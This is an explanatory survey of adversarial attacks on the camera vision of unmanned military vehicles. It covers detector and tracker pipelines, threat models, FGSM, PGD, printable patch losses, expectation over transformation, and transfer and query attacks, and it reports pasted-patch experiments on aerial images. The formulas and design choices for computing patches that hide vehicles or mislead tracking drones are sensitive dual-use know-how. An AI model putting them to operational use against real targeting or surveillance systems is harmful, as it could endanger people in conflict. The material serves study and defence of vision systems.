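# Adversarial attacks on the camera vision of unmanned military vehicles

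## How unmanned vehicles see and how their vision can be attacked

Adversarial attacks on camera vision are deliberate changes to a scene, a camera or a stored image that make a neural network give a wrong output. Many unmanned aircraft, and some ground vehicles, now depend on such networks. The network finds objects in the camera image, labels them and tracks one while the vehicle steers towards it or keeps it in view. A printed pattern on a roof, altered pixels in a video feed or sound aimed at a camera mount can make one of these steps fail under some conditions. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than a decade, mostly on civilian models and ordinary photographs.

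Armies equip drones with onboard computer vision largely because radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish its approach using its own camera no longer needs that link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drone strikes succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. These figures are estimates based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not trial results.

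### One frame through the vehicle

SCOUT, a university prototype, is a small interceptor drone that guards a boundary against an incoming drone. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes its whole chain from camera to velocity command. The camera sends images to an onboard computer, which keeps only the newest frame waiting to be processed. An object detector called YOLO26n, a small member of the widely used YOLO family, draws a box around anything it scores as a drone. A tracker called ByteTrack then links that box to boxes in earlier frames. A filter rejects the box if its centre has jumped by more than twice the diagonal of the last accepted box, unless its confidence is higher than every score in the previous ten frames.

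The controller receives only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical offsets of the box from the centre of the image, and turns them into sideways and vertical speed. As the drone moves, its view changes, and the next frame gives the controller new offsets. Engineers call this a closed loop.

The perception chain runs 48 times a second, and the software drops a target after half a second without a valid detection. An attack therefore has to blank the detector for about 24 frames in a row. Blanking a single frame has almost no effect because the design tolerates such gaps. Even with no attacker present, only 92.2% of frames produced a valid detection.

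### What a detector outputs

For each candidate object, a detector outputs a box (four numbers for position and size), a class such as "truck", and a confidence score for that class. Some models also output an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. In models without one, the class confidence serves the same purpose (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

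The raw output usually contains far more boxes than there are objects. Software first discards every box below a confidence threshold. Most detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

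YOLO26 does not use this clean-up step, which *YOLO26* (2025) criticises for adding delay and needing hand-set thresholds. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) traces the idea of removing it to YOLOv10 and notes that YOLO11 to YOLO13 went back to using it. Some published attacks slow the system down by flooding the clean-up step with false boxes, and a detector without the step can't be slowed in this way.

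### Trackers and video classifiers

SCOUT tracks objects by running the detector on every new frame and linking the results, a method called tracking by detection. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic version that combines two older tools. A Kalman filter predicts where each box should appear next, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs predictions with new boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. ByteTrack adds a second round of matching for weak detections. SCOUT matches boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50 first, and boxes between 0.06 and 0.50 can still continue an existing track.

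Single-object trackers do not need to know the target's class. Someone marks the target in one frame, the template, and the network searches each later frame for the region that best matches it. Camera drones that follow a person use this method, and *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how the box around the matched region steers the aircraft. The drone turns or shifts to keep the box in the centre, and flies forward or back to keep it the same size as in the template. If the box shrinks, the controller treats the target as receding and moves the drone forward. An attacker who can shrink the box can therefore pull the drone closer.

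A video classifier takes a whole clip, say 16 frames, as a single input and outputs a score for each action or event on a fixed list, such as "person digging". It usually draws no boxes. Because it combines the frames, its scores depend on motion as well as appearance, and an attacker can spread a perturbation over the clip or concentrate it in a few frames. Video classifiers are suited to analyzing surveillance footage. The steering chains above do not contain one, so a successful attack on a video classifier is weak evidence that a similar attack would work on a drone that follows a truck.

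### Where the operator comes in

CSIS describes a common Ukrainian arrangement in which a pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on the video feed and switches on a lock, and the onboard tracker then flies the last stretch. Interceptor drones work similarly. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the operator confirms a target from up to 2 kilometres away and presses a button. Ukraine's longer-range strike drones hand over control to the software earlier. According to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the operator flies the drone to a designated map square, and the software then recognises equipment, marks it and steers the dive.

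US policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the target. According to the definitions reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

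The network an attacker goes after depends on whether a person or software picks the target. If a person picks it by eye, hiding a truck from the detector achieves little, and the attack has to break the tracker after lock-on. If software picks it, the detector's errors directly affect the choice.

The few examples of software making that choice are recent. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported a Swedish demonstration. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling, adds that the drone ranked several objects, put an armoured engineering vehicle first and bombed it without the standby pilot intervening. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a drone developer's claim that ten drones selected and attacked Russian soldiers on their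 own in mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such systems.

### Adversarial examples and what attackers want from them

If a model gives the correct answer *y* for an image *x*, an adversarial example is an altered image *x* + *δ* for which it gives a different answer. Attackers usually limit the perturbation *δ* in one of two ways. They either spread it across the whole image and keep it too faint for a person to notice, or confine it to one region, called an adversarial patch, where it can be as conspicuous as they like. They compute *δ* by running an optimisation procedure against a model.

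An attacker may try to hide an object from a detector by pushing its objectness or confidence score below the threshold. The same methods can be reversed to make the detector report objects that are not there. A subtler attack leaves the bounding box in place but changes the class, so that a tank is labelled as a lorry. Some attacks only try to make the system too slow to use.

An attacker can also make the tracker lose its target, move the box to another object, swap the identities of two objects or, as with the follow-me drones, change the size of the box. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that suppressing a detector in one frame may matter little if the system recovers the object's identity later. But *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes attacks in which one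 poisoned frame causes a drift that grows over later frames.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. *ARMOR* (2026) defines one for aerial images, in which the attacker puts a patch on a car's roof so that the car escapes detection. In the milder version, the attacker has a public pre-trained model and suitable training images but knows nothing of the defence, and hopes that a patch computed on the public model will also work against the real one. In the harsher version, the attacker has the defended model's parameters and designs the patch to get past the defence.

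White-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, are the harsher kind. In a black-box attack the internals are hidden, though the attacker may be able to send the model images and read the results. Military systems seem likely to fall between the two. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models, which gives an opponent a reasonably similar model to practise on, and that they encrypt the onboard software, which makes the exact model harder to extract from a captured drone. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy the same commercial drone and reverse-engineer it.

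Access to the image matters just as much. A digital attack changes pixel values directly, so the attacker must first get into the vehicle's computer or its video stream. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) lists the exploitation of recorded video among the known attacks on drone functions. But an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to stop the drone. A physical attack doesn't require breaking into the system, because it changes what is in front of the lens or how the camera works. *Banshee* (2026), for example, uses sound against a stabilised camera mount to make the tracker switch targets. A printed pattern, however, must still work despite the effects of ink, distance, viewing angle, weather and the camera's own processing.

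Some perturbations are made for a single image, while others, called universal perturbations, work on many images the attacker has never seen. These are harder to make and usually weaker, but a moving camera never records the same image twice, so a pattern painted on a vehicle has to be close to universal.

Speed is another reason to compute the attack pattern beforehand. In timings that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the fastest methods needed up to 0.05 seconds per image, and the slow ones took between one minute and more than ten. SCOUT processes a frame in about 0.02 seconds. Newer hardware narrows the gap, but most physical attackers still compute the pattern beforehand and choose only when to show it. Dela Cruz and colleagues review objects designed to display patterns this way, including clothing that becomes adversarial when its wearer heats it.

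### Attack success rate and mAP

Suppose a test set contains five trucks. The detector returns five boxes, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. The box at 0.60 is a false alarm on a haystack, the other four are correct, and the detector misses one truck.

Average precision is higher when a detector ranks correct boxes above false ones. It is calculated by going down the ranked list and noting, at each correct box, what share of the boxes so far are correct, which here gives 1, 1, 1 and 4/5. The sum of these shares divided by the number of trucks is 3.8/5, or 0.76. (Standard software computes this as the area under a curve, with some smoothing.) Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this figure over all classes, and often also over several settings of how closely a box must overlap the true one to count as correct.

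Now the attacker puts a patch on each of the five trucks, and the boxes at 0.90 and 0.85 vanish. Average precision drops to (1 + 2/3)/5, or 0.33. The attack success rate is 50% if it is calculated over only the four trucks that the detector found before. Counting every undetected truck gives three out of five, or 60%, but this includes a truck that the detector had missed without the patch. Definitions in the literature vary even more widely. One attack in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues counts as successful only when every box in the image disappears.

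Suppose instead that the patch only lowers the two scores to 0.45 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.50 still removes both trucks, so the success rate is still 50%. But average precision normally includes low-scoring boxes, and it is now 0.64. With SCOUT's settings, ByteTrack could also keep following either truck if it already had a track for it. The same patch can therefore look strong, modest or useless depending on whether the test measures detections above the threshold, average precision or tracking.

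A detector's accuracy before an attack matters too. According to *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8*, good general-purpose detectors struggle to exceed an mAP of 0.30 on drone images even without an attack, because the objects are small. Detection scores also don't measure how an attack affects flight. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, most work stops at these scores and never models how an error passes through the autopilot.

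### Adversarial patterns, camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar images

A detector can miss or mislabel a vehicle without an adversarial attack. Ordinary camouflage hides or breaks up the cues that both people and machines use, and making it doesn't require a neural network. A decoy supplies those cues where there is no vehicle. An inflatable tank, for example, has the outline of a tank, so a network that labels it "tank" is doing what it was trained to do. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's defence ministry says its software tells decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat.

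An image can also be out of distribution, or unlike the training data, without anyone planning it. Snow on a truck or a home-made cage welded over a turret may be enough. Trucks with zebra stripes, which Russian forces have used against drones, may be another example, unless someone computed the stripes to fool a model.

An adversarial pattern in the strict sense is produced by optimisation, and its effect depends on the exact arrangement of its colours. Researchers can test for this by painting one vehicle with the computed pattern and another with the same colours, shuffled, over the same area. If the detector misses both equally often, the computation added nothing and any unusual paint would have worked as well. Most patches are also out of distribution, meaning they look unlike the detector's training images, so without this control a missed detection could be due to either the optimised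 arrangement or the unfamiliar appearance.

### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can prove that perturbations exist for a class of models, or that a defence holds up to a stated size of change, but it leaves out rain and motion blur. Computer experiments on stored images can cover thousands of cases and compare attacks fairly, but many of them assume that the attacker has perfect control of every pixel. Trials with printed patterns remove that assumption and measure how much of the effect remains when a real camera views the pattern. These trials are often done at short range with a stationary camera.

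Testing whether a detection error makes a vehicle steer wrongly requires a closed-loop experiment, in which the controller's output affects the next camera frame. Driving and flight simulators can do this cheaply, but they render the images and only approximate a real camera and real motion. Trials on moving vehicles use a real camera and real motion, but they are expensive, so the runs are few and the vehicles tend to be ones that a university can build or buy. Government programmes can test military sensors and models, but they publish little of what they find. War provides real conditions but no control group. A photograph of a truck painted with stripes shows only that someone thought the paint worth trying. Finding out whether the paint made a drone miss the truck would require the onboard video and the detector's scores, and armies seldom release either.

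## How an adversarial image is computed

To train a neural network, engineers measure its error with a loss function, whose value is high when the output is wrong. They calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

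Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network label *x* + *r* as *l*. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) instead. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any label other than *l*. They tuned the constant *c* to get a small change that still produced the wrong label.

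In one comparison using images of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step. The image *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The network's weights are *θ*, the correct label is *y* and the loss is *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*). The attacker may change each number in *x* by at most *ε*.

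The gradient *g* = ∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is a list of *n* slopes, and *gᵢ* is the rate at which the loss rises as input *i* rises. For a small perturbation *δ*, the loss is roughly

*L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ≈ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *gₙδₙ*

Each product involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where *gᵢ* is positive, the best choice is to raise the input by the full *ε*, and where it is negative, to lower it by the full *ε*. That gives the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM:

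*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so the attack uses the full allowance even where the slope is shallow. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield all *n* slopes, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

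A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose one detects trucks in colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 30,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, the logit *s*, which it converts to a confidence with 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). For an image that contains a truck, the logit is 3, so the confidence is 0.95.

The attacker changes every input by 2/255, or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and chooses each direction to lower the score. If the average absolute weight is 0.02, the score falls by

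*ε* × average weight × *n* = (2/255) × 0.02 × 30,000 ≈ 4.7

The logit is now about −1.7 and the confidence 0.15. If the attacker had instead tossed a coin for each input to decide whether to add or subtract 2/255, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would grow only with the square root of *n*. It would be (2/255) × 0.02 × √30,000, or about 0.03, too small to notice in the output. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an adversarial perturbation of the same size. The gap between the adversarial and random shifts grows with the number of inputs, provided that the average weight doesn't shrink in proportion.

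Goodfellow and colleagues found that the step also works on nonlinear networks. With *ε* = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On ordinary photographs, an *ε* of only 0.007 was enough to change a larger network's label.

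### Many small steps

In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so a single long step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π( *x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)) )

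Here *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the step length. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed region. When each input may change by at most *ε*, projection clips each input to that range. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set *ε* to 8 and *α* to 2 on the 0–255 scale. An input that starts at 100 may range from 92 to 108, so if a step takes it from 107 to 109, projection sets it to 108.

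The procedure usually starts from a random point within the allowed region, and a careful attacker runs it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same. This suggests that a gradient-based search rarely misses a much better attack, though the result doesn't rule out an isolated one.

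The extra steps matter most against a hardened network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A defence tested only against the one-step method may therefore look stronger than it is.

To attack an object detector, the attacker uses the same procedure with a different loss. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a detector's training loss adds up separate errors for class, objectness and box position. Raising the total loss causes an error without controlling which kind, so an attacker who wants a specific kind targets only one part of the loss. For video, the attacker can optimise the pixels of several frames together.

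### The patch loss

A truck's crew can't alter every pixel in an image by two brightness levels, but they can paint the roof any colours. In the linear example, suppose the roof is mid-grey and the crew paints a patch that fills 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 inputs. Paint can change each input by up to 0.5, so the score could fall by up to 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,200 = 12, far more than it fell when the faint perturbation changed all 30,000 inputs.

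The same sum shows what distance does. From twice as far away the patch fills 10 by 10 pixels and can shift the score by only 3, and from four times as far by 0.75. (The truck shrinks too, which this simple model ignores.)

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a patch meant to work in any scene. They repeatedly pasted it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels to raise the average log-probability of one chosen class, "toaster". Printed as a sticker and placed beside a real banana, the patch made a classifier report a toaster with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of an actual toaster was much less effective.

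Brown and colleagues expected that an object detector would simply report a toaster where the sticker was and still find everything else. Hiding an object takes a different loss. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed one to hide people from YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector:

*L* = *L*obj + *α* · *L*nps + *β* · *L*tv

*L*obj is the highest objectness score in the image. The attack minimizes the highest score because one detected box is enough to raise an alarm, and lowering the average could leave that box's score unchanged. Each step lowers the score of whichever box currently ranks highest, and when another box takes its place, the following steps lower that one.

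*L*nps, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest colour in a list that a printer can reproduce. Without it, the optimiser may rely on vivid colours that come out duller on paper.

*L*tv, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes of colour. It compares each pixel with the neighbours below and to the right, squares the two differences, adds them and takes the square root, then sums the results over the patch. A black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares scores about 1.41 per pixel, while a smooth ramp from black to white across 100 pixels scores about 0.01. From far enough away, a camera blends the checkerboard into flat grey but still records the ramp. The penalty therefore steers the optimiser towards broad blobs of colour, which remain visible when the camera is distant or the image is slightly blurred.

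The constants *α* (not the step length used earlier) and *β* set how much attack strength to give up for printability and smoothness. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial and error. They started with a patch of random pixels, pasted it over each person the detector had found, ran the detector again and adjusted only the patch.

When patches were pasted digitally into test photographs, the detector found 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise in the same place, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the loss. Random noise is a looser control than a shuffled copy of the patch, because it differs from the patch in its colours as well as their arrangement.

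The choice of score made a large difference. When Thys and colleagues minimised the confidence for the class "person" instead of objectness, the detector still found 78% of people. Attacking class scores tended to change the label rather than remove the box. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. If a detector has no objectness output, the attacker can target only the class confidence, so the patch may relabel a vehicle instead of hiding it.

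### Averaging over distance, angle and light

A pattern computed for one exact view often stops working when the camera moves slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the movement in the optimisation, a technique they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range *T* of transformations, such as changes of distance, angle, lighting and blur, and looks for the pattern with the best average result over all of them:

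maximise E[ log *P*(*y*′ | *t*(*x*′)) ] − *λ* · E[ *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ], with *t* drawn at random from *T*

E stands for the average over random draws of the transformation *t*. The first term is the log-probability of the attacker's chosen label *y*′ after *t* is applied to the altered object *x*′. The second term measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and *λ* sets its weight. The second term isn't needed for a patch that can look like anything.

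Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so at each step the optimiser draws a batch of random views, finds the gradient for each and moves the pattern along the average gradient. This requires every transformation to have a usable gradient, as rotation, scaling, brightness changes and blur do. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used the fact that, from a fixed viewpoint, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface texture. They used batches of 40 views, with at least eight new ones each time.

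With flat images, the method produced the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views, averaged over 1,000 images. With computer-rendered 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier usually labelled a rifle.

These averages cover only the range of views the attacker chose. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee outside that range, and that a wider range generally needs a more visible change. Their solid objects could face any direction, but the farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. When a drone dives from 500 metres to 5 metres, its target becomes a hundred times wider in the camera image. A patch that works throughout the dive would need some detail coarse enough to register in a few pixels and some that still works when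 the roof fills the frame, and both may need the same space on the patch.

### Attacks without the model's internals

All of these methods need the gradient, which requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples fool networks trained on entirely different images, although the rates were often low. Between two similar small networks, 6.6% of the examples transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

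Attackers are more likely to succeed if they use several substitute models at once. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses on all the substitutes. This penalises patterns that exploit the quirks of only one model. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and found that it also fooled a fifth, but it had to be considerably larger than a patch made for a known model.

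An attack computed on a substitute model works much better when the substitute closely resembles the target. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD with full knowledge of its weights cut this to 50.0%. The same attack cut it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy hardened in the same way, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy of the same design that had not been hardened. The patches of Thys and colleagues transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector of quite different design. Further training by a drone's makers could therefore weaken an attack computed on the open-source model they started from.

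Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, call this partial knowledge "grey-box". They also describe attacks that query the target itself. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the slope for input *i* without seeing any weights, by raising that input by a small amount *h*, then lowering it, and comparing the two losses:

*gᵢ* ≈ [ *L*(*x* + *h* at input *i*) − *L*(*x* − *h* at input *i*) ] / 2*h*

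With 30,000 inputs, this takes 60,000 queries for one gradient. At the SCOUT interceptor's 48 frames a second, one step takes about 21 minutes. Attackers can save queries by changing many inputs at once in random directions and averaging the results, which gives a rougher gradient. Another way to save queries is to optimise a patch made of a few hundred coloured squares.

Query attacks suit online services that accept any image and return scores. An attacker cannot query a drone in flight this way, so they need a captured or purchased unit on a bench and some way to feed it images. If the unit shows only a final box, without a score, most small changes to the image have no visible effect, which makes the slope much harder to estimate.

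### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can compute adversarial examples reliably, but they don't agree on why such examples exist. The reason affects whether better training could remove them and how well an attack built for one model should work on another.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial images to the near-linearity of neural networks. Designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train, but when a nearly linear score depends on many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score, as in the sum above. On this account, adversarial images fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets, and any step that moves far enough in the right direction will produce one. Two models that learn similar weights for the same task should then share many weaknesses, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. When a deep network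 and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial version. Many modern networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, and the paper's method finds every bend along a line between two images. It showed that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and that the line between them crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. The assumption is therefore not strictly true. PGD's advantage over the one-step method also suggests that the loss is not linear, since one step would be optimal if it were.

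These results refute the strict version of the theory, but a curve with many slight bends can still rise steadily. Near-linearity is therefore still a good explanation of why the one-step method works as often as it does, though it explains little about why networks learn such fragile weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces that fragility to the data. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if *y* · *f*(*x*) stays positive on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Some useful features are not robust. They are faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice, and nothing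 in ordinary training discourages a model from using them.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set showed dogs labelled as cats. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

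The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 when the wrong labels were picked at random, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the class named by the wrong label. Attacks also transferred more often to network designs that learned more from these mislabelled images, as one would expect if different networks pick up the same faint patterns.

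Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns carry much information about the objects. They trained networks on images containing only the fragile features, both with labels and with methods that don't use them, such as restoring noisy pictures. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what the networks had learned, compared with networks trained on normal images. On one dataset, the fragile features gave 0.65 of normal performance with labelled training, but only 0.14 and 0.07 with two of the label-free methods. Robust features gave more than 0.77 with all three. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

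That is a fair objection to calling these features real properties of cats or trucks, but the problem remains for anyone who trains a detector on labelled images, because the shortcuts work in that setting. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples that don't use such features and don't transfer between models.

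In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a newer explanation based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, usually harmlessly, but an attacker can activate many of them a little at once so that the interference adds up on one target. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduced overlap, and they had to measure overlap indirectly.

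*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this idea with fragile features. In a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up makes that outcome likely because, with the published settings, the attacker's total budget works out to roughly 1, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2, so an attack could outweigh any of them. Superposition is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence from full-size networks is still limited.

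### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile features help with normal images, a network that stops using them should become less accurate. The network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after training to resist attack. Ilyas and colleagues derive such a loss of accuracy in a simple mathematical model with two overlapping clouds of data points. To resist attack in this model, a classifier has to give less weight to directions that separate the clouds well but along which a small change can move a point from one cloud to the other.

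Making a classifier robust does not always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a very similar case in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Training on adversarial digits cut the error rate of one of Goodfellow's networks on normal digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the data, the size of the allowed change and the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against a strong attack learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image. This is a concern for drones because their onboard computers tend to run small models, although a modern compact detector is far larger than those test networks.

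### What theory leaves open about a camera in the field

Most of this theory concerns classifiers and perturbations with a strict limit on size, but a painted roof has no such limit. A proof that a network resists changes of 8 brightness levels therefore does not cover a patch that turns grey metal bright orange. Even if adversarial examples exist in principle, there may be no printable one for a given vehicle, seen through a given lens over a whole approach.

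Whether an adversarial image works against a particular vehicle depends on details that are usually secret or unmeasured. These include the data used for the final round of training, how the software shrinks each frame before the network receives it, and the compression and sharpening inside the camera. An attacker can include guesses about all of these in the range of transformations, but the computed success rate then depends on those guesses.

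A patch's average success over random views also doesn't show how long it can hide a target without interruption. Suppose a patch hides a truck in 90% of random views. If frames were independent, the chance of hiding it for the 24 consecutive frames that SCOUT takes to drop a target would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and one that fails may keep failing for a whole stretch of the approach. A patch that works intermittently can have the same average as one that hides the truck for several seconds and then stops working at close range.

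## Computer experiments on overhead images

Most studies of attacks on aerial detectors begin with stored images, and many use nothing else. Software pastes a computed pattern onto the vehicles or aircraft in each image, runs the detector and counts how many it misses.

### How many pixels a vehicle covers

Street-level photographs usually show cars upright and fairly large. In a drone's image, a car can point in any direction, its size changes with altitude, and it may cover only a few pixels. An object *L* metres long at a distance of *d* metres has a length in pixels of

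*f* × *L* / *d*

where *f* is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a small drone's camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide, a field of view of 84 degrees and an *f* of about 711. From 100 metres, a 5-metre vehicle is 711 × 5 / 100, or about 36 pixels long. A telephoto lens that narrows the view to 10 degrees would raise *f* to about 7,315.

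| Distance | 5 m vehicle, 84° view | 2 m roof patch, 84° view | 5 m vehicle, 10° view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 178 pixels | 71 pixels | wider than the image |
| 60 m | 59 | 24 | 610 |
| 100 m | 36 | 14 | 366 |
| 500 m | 7 | 3 | 73 |
| 1,000 m | 4 | 1 | 37 |

The detector may receive even fewer pixels, because software often shrinks the frame first. Shrinking it from 1,280 to 640 pixels wide halves every number in the table. The 2-metre patch covers a total area of about 5,000 pixels at 20 metres but about 200 at 100 metres.

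Published tests often use fairly large targets. The aircraft in *ColorFD* (2026), a test of black-box attacks, are about 30 to 300 pixels across. A 5-metre car would be that size in the wide-angle camera's image at distances of 12 to 118 metres.

### Patches pasted onto aircraft and vehicles

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to hide aircraft from detection software. Most of them worked at the Dutch research institute TNO, and some at the Dutch defence ministry. In their scenario, software screens drone footage and passes only its detections to an analyst, so the analyst never sees an aircraft that the software misses.

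The attack on YOLOv2 used full knowledge of the model's weights and the patch loss of Thys and colleagues. The researchers used 2,200 images to compute the patch and 850 to test it, all from DOTA, a public set of satellite and Google Earth pictures. An overhead image has no fixed "up", so they rotated the patch to random angles during optimisation, and the finished patches consist mostly of circular shapes.

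A patch one-tenth as long and wide as the aircraft's bounding box, or 1% of its area, cut average precision to 37.8%, while random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%. A patch twice as long and wide cut it to 5.6%, but random noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. The small patch is therefore clearer evidence that the computed pattern matters, although the large one hides aircraft better.
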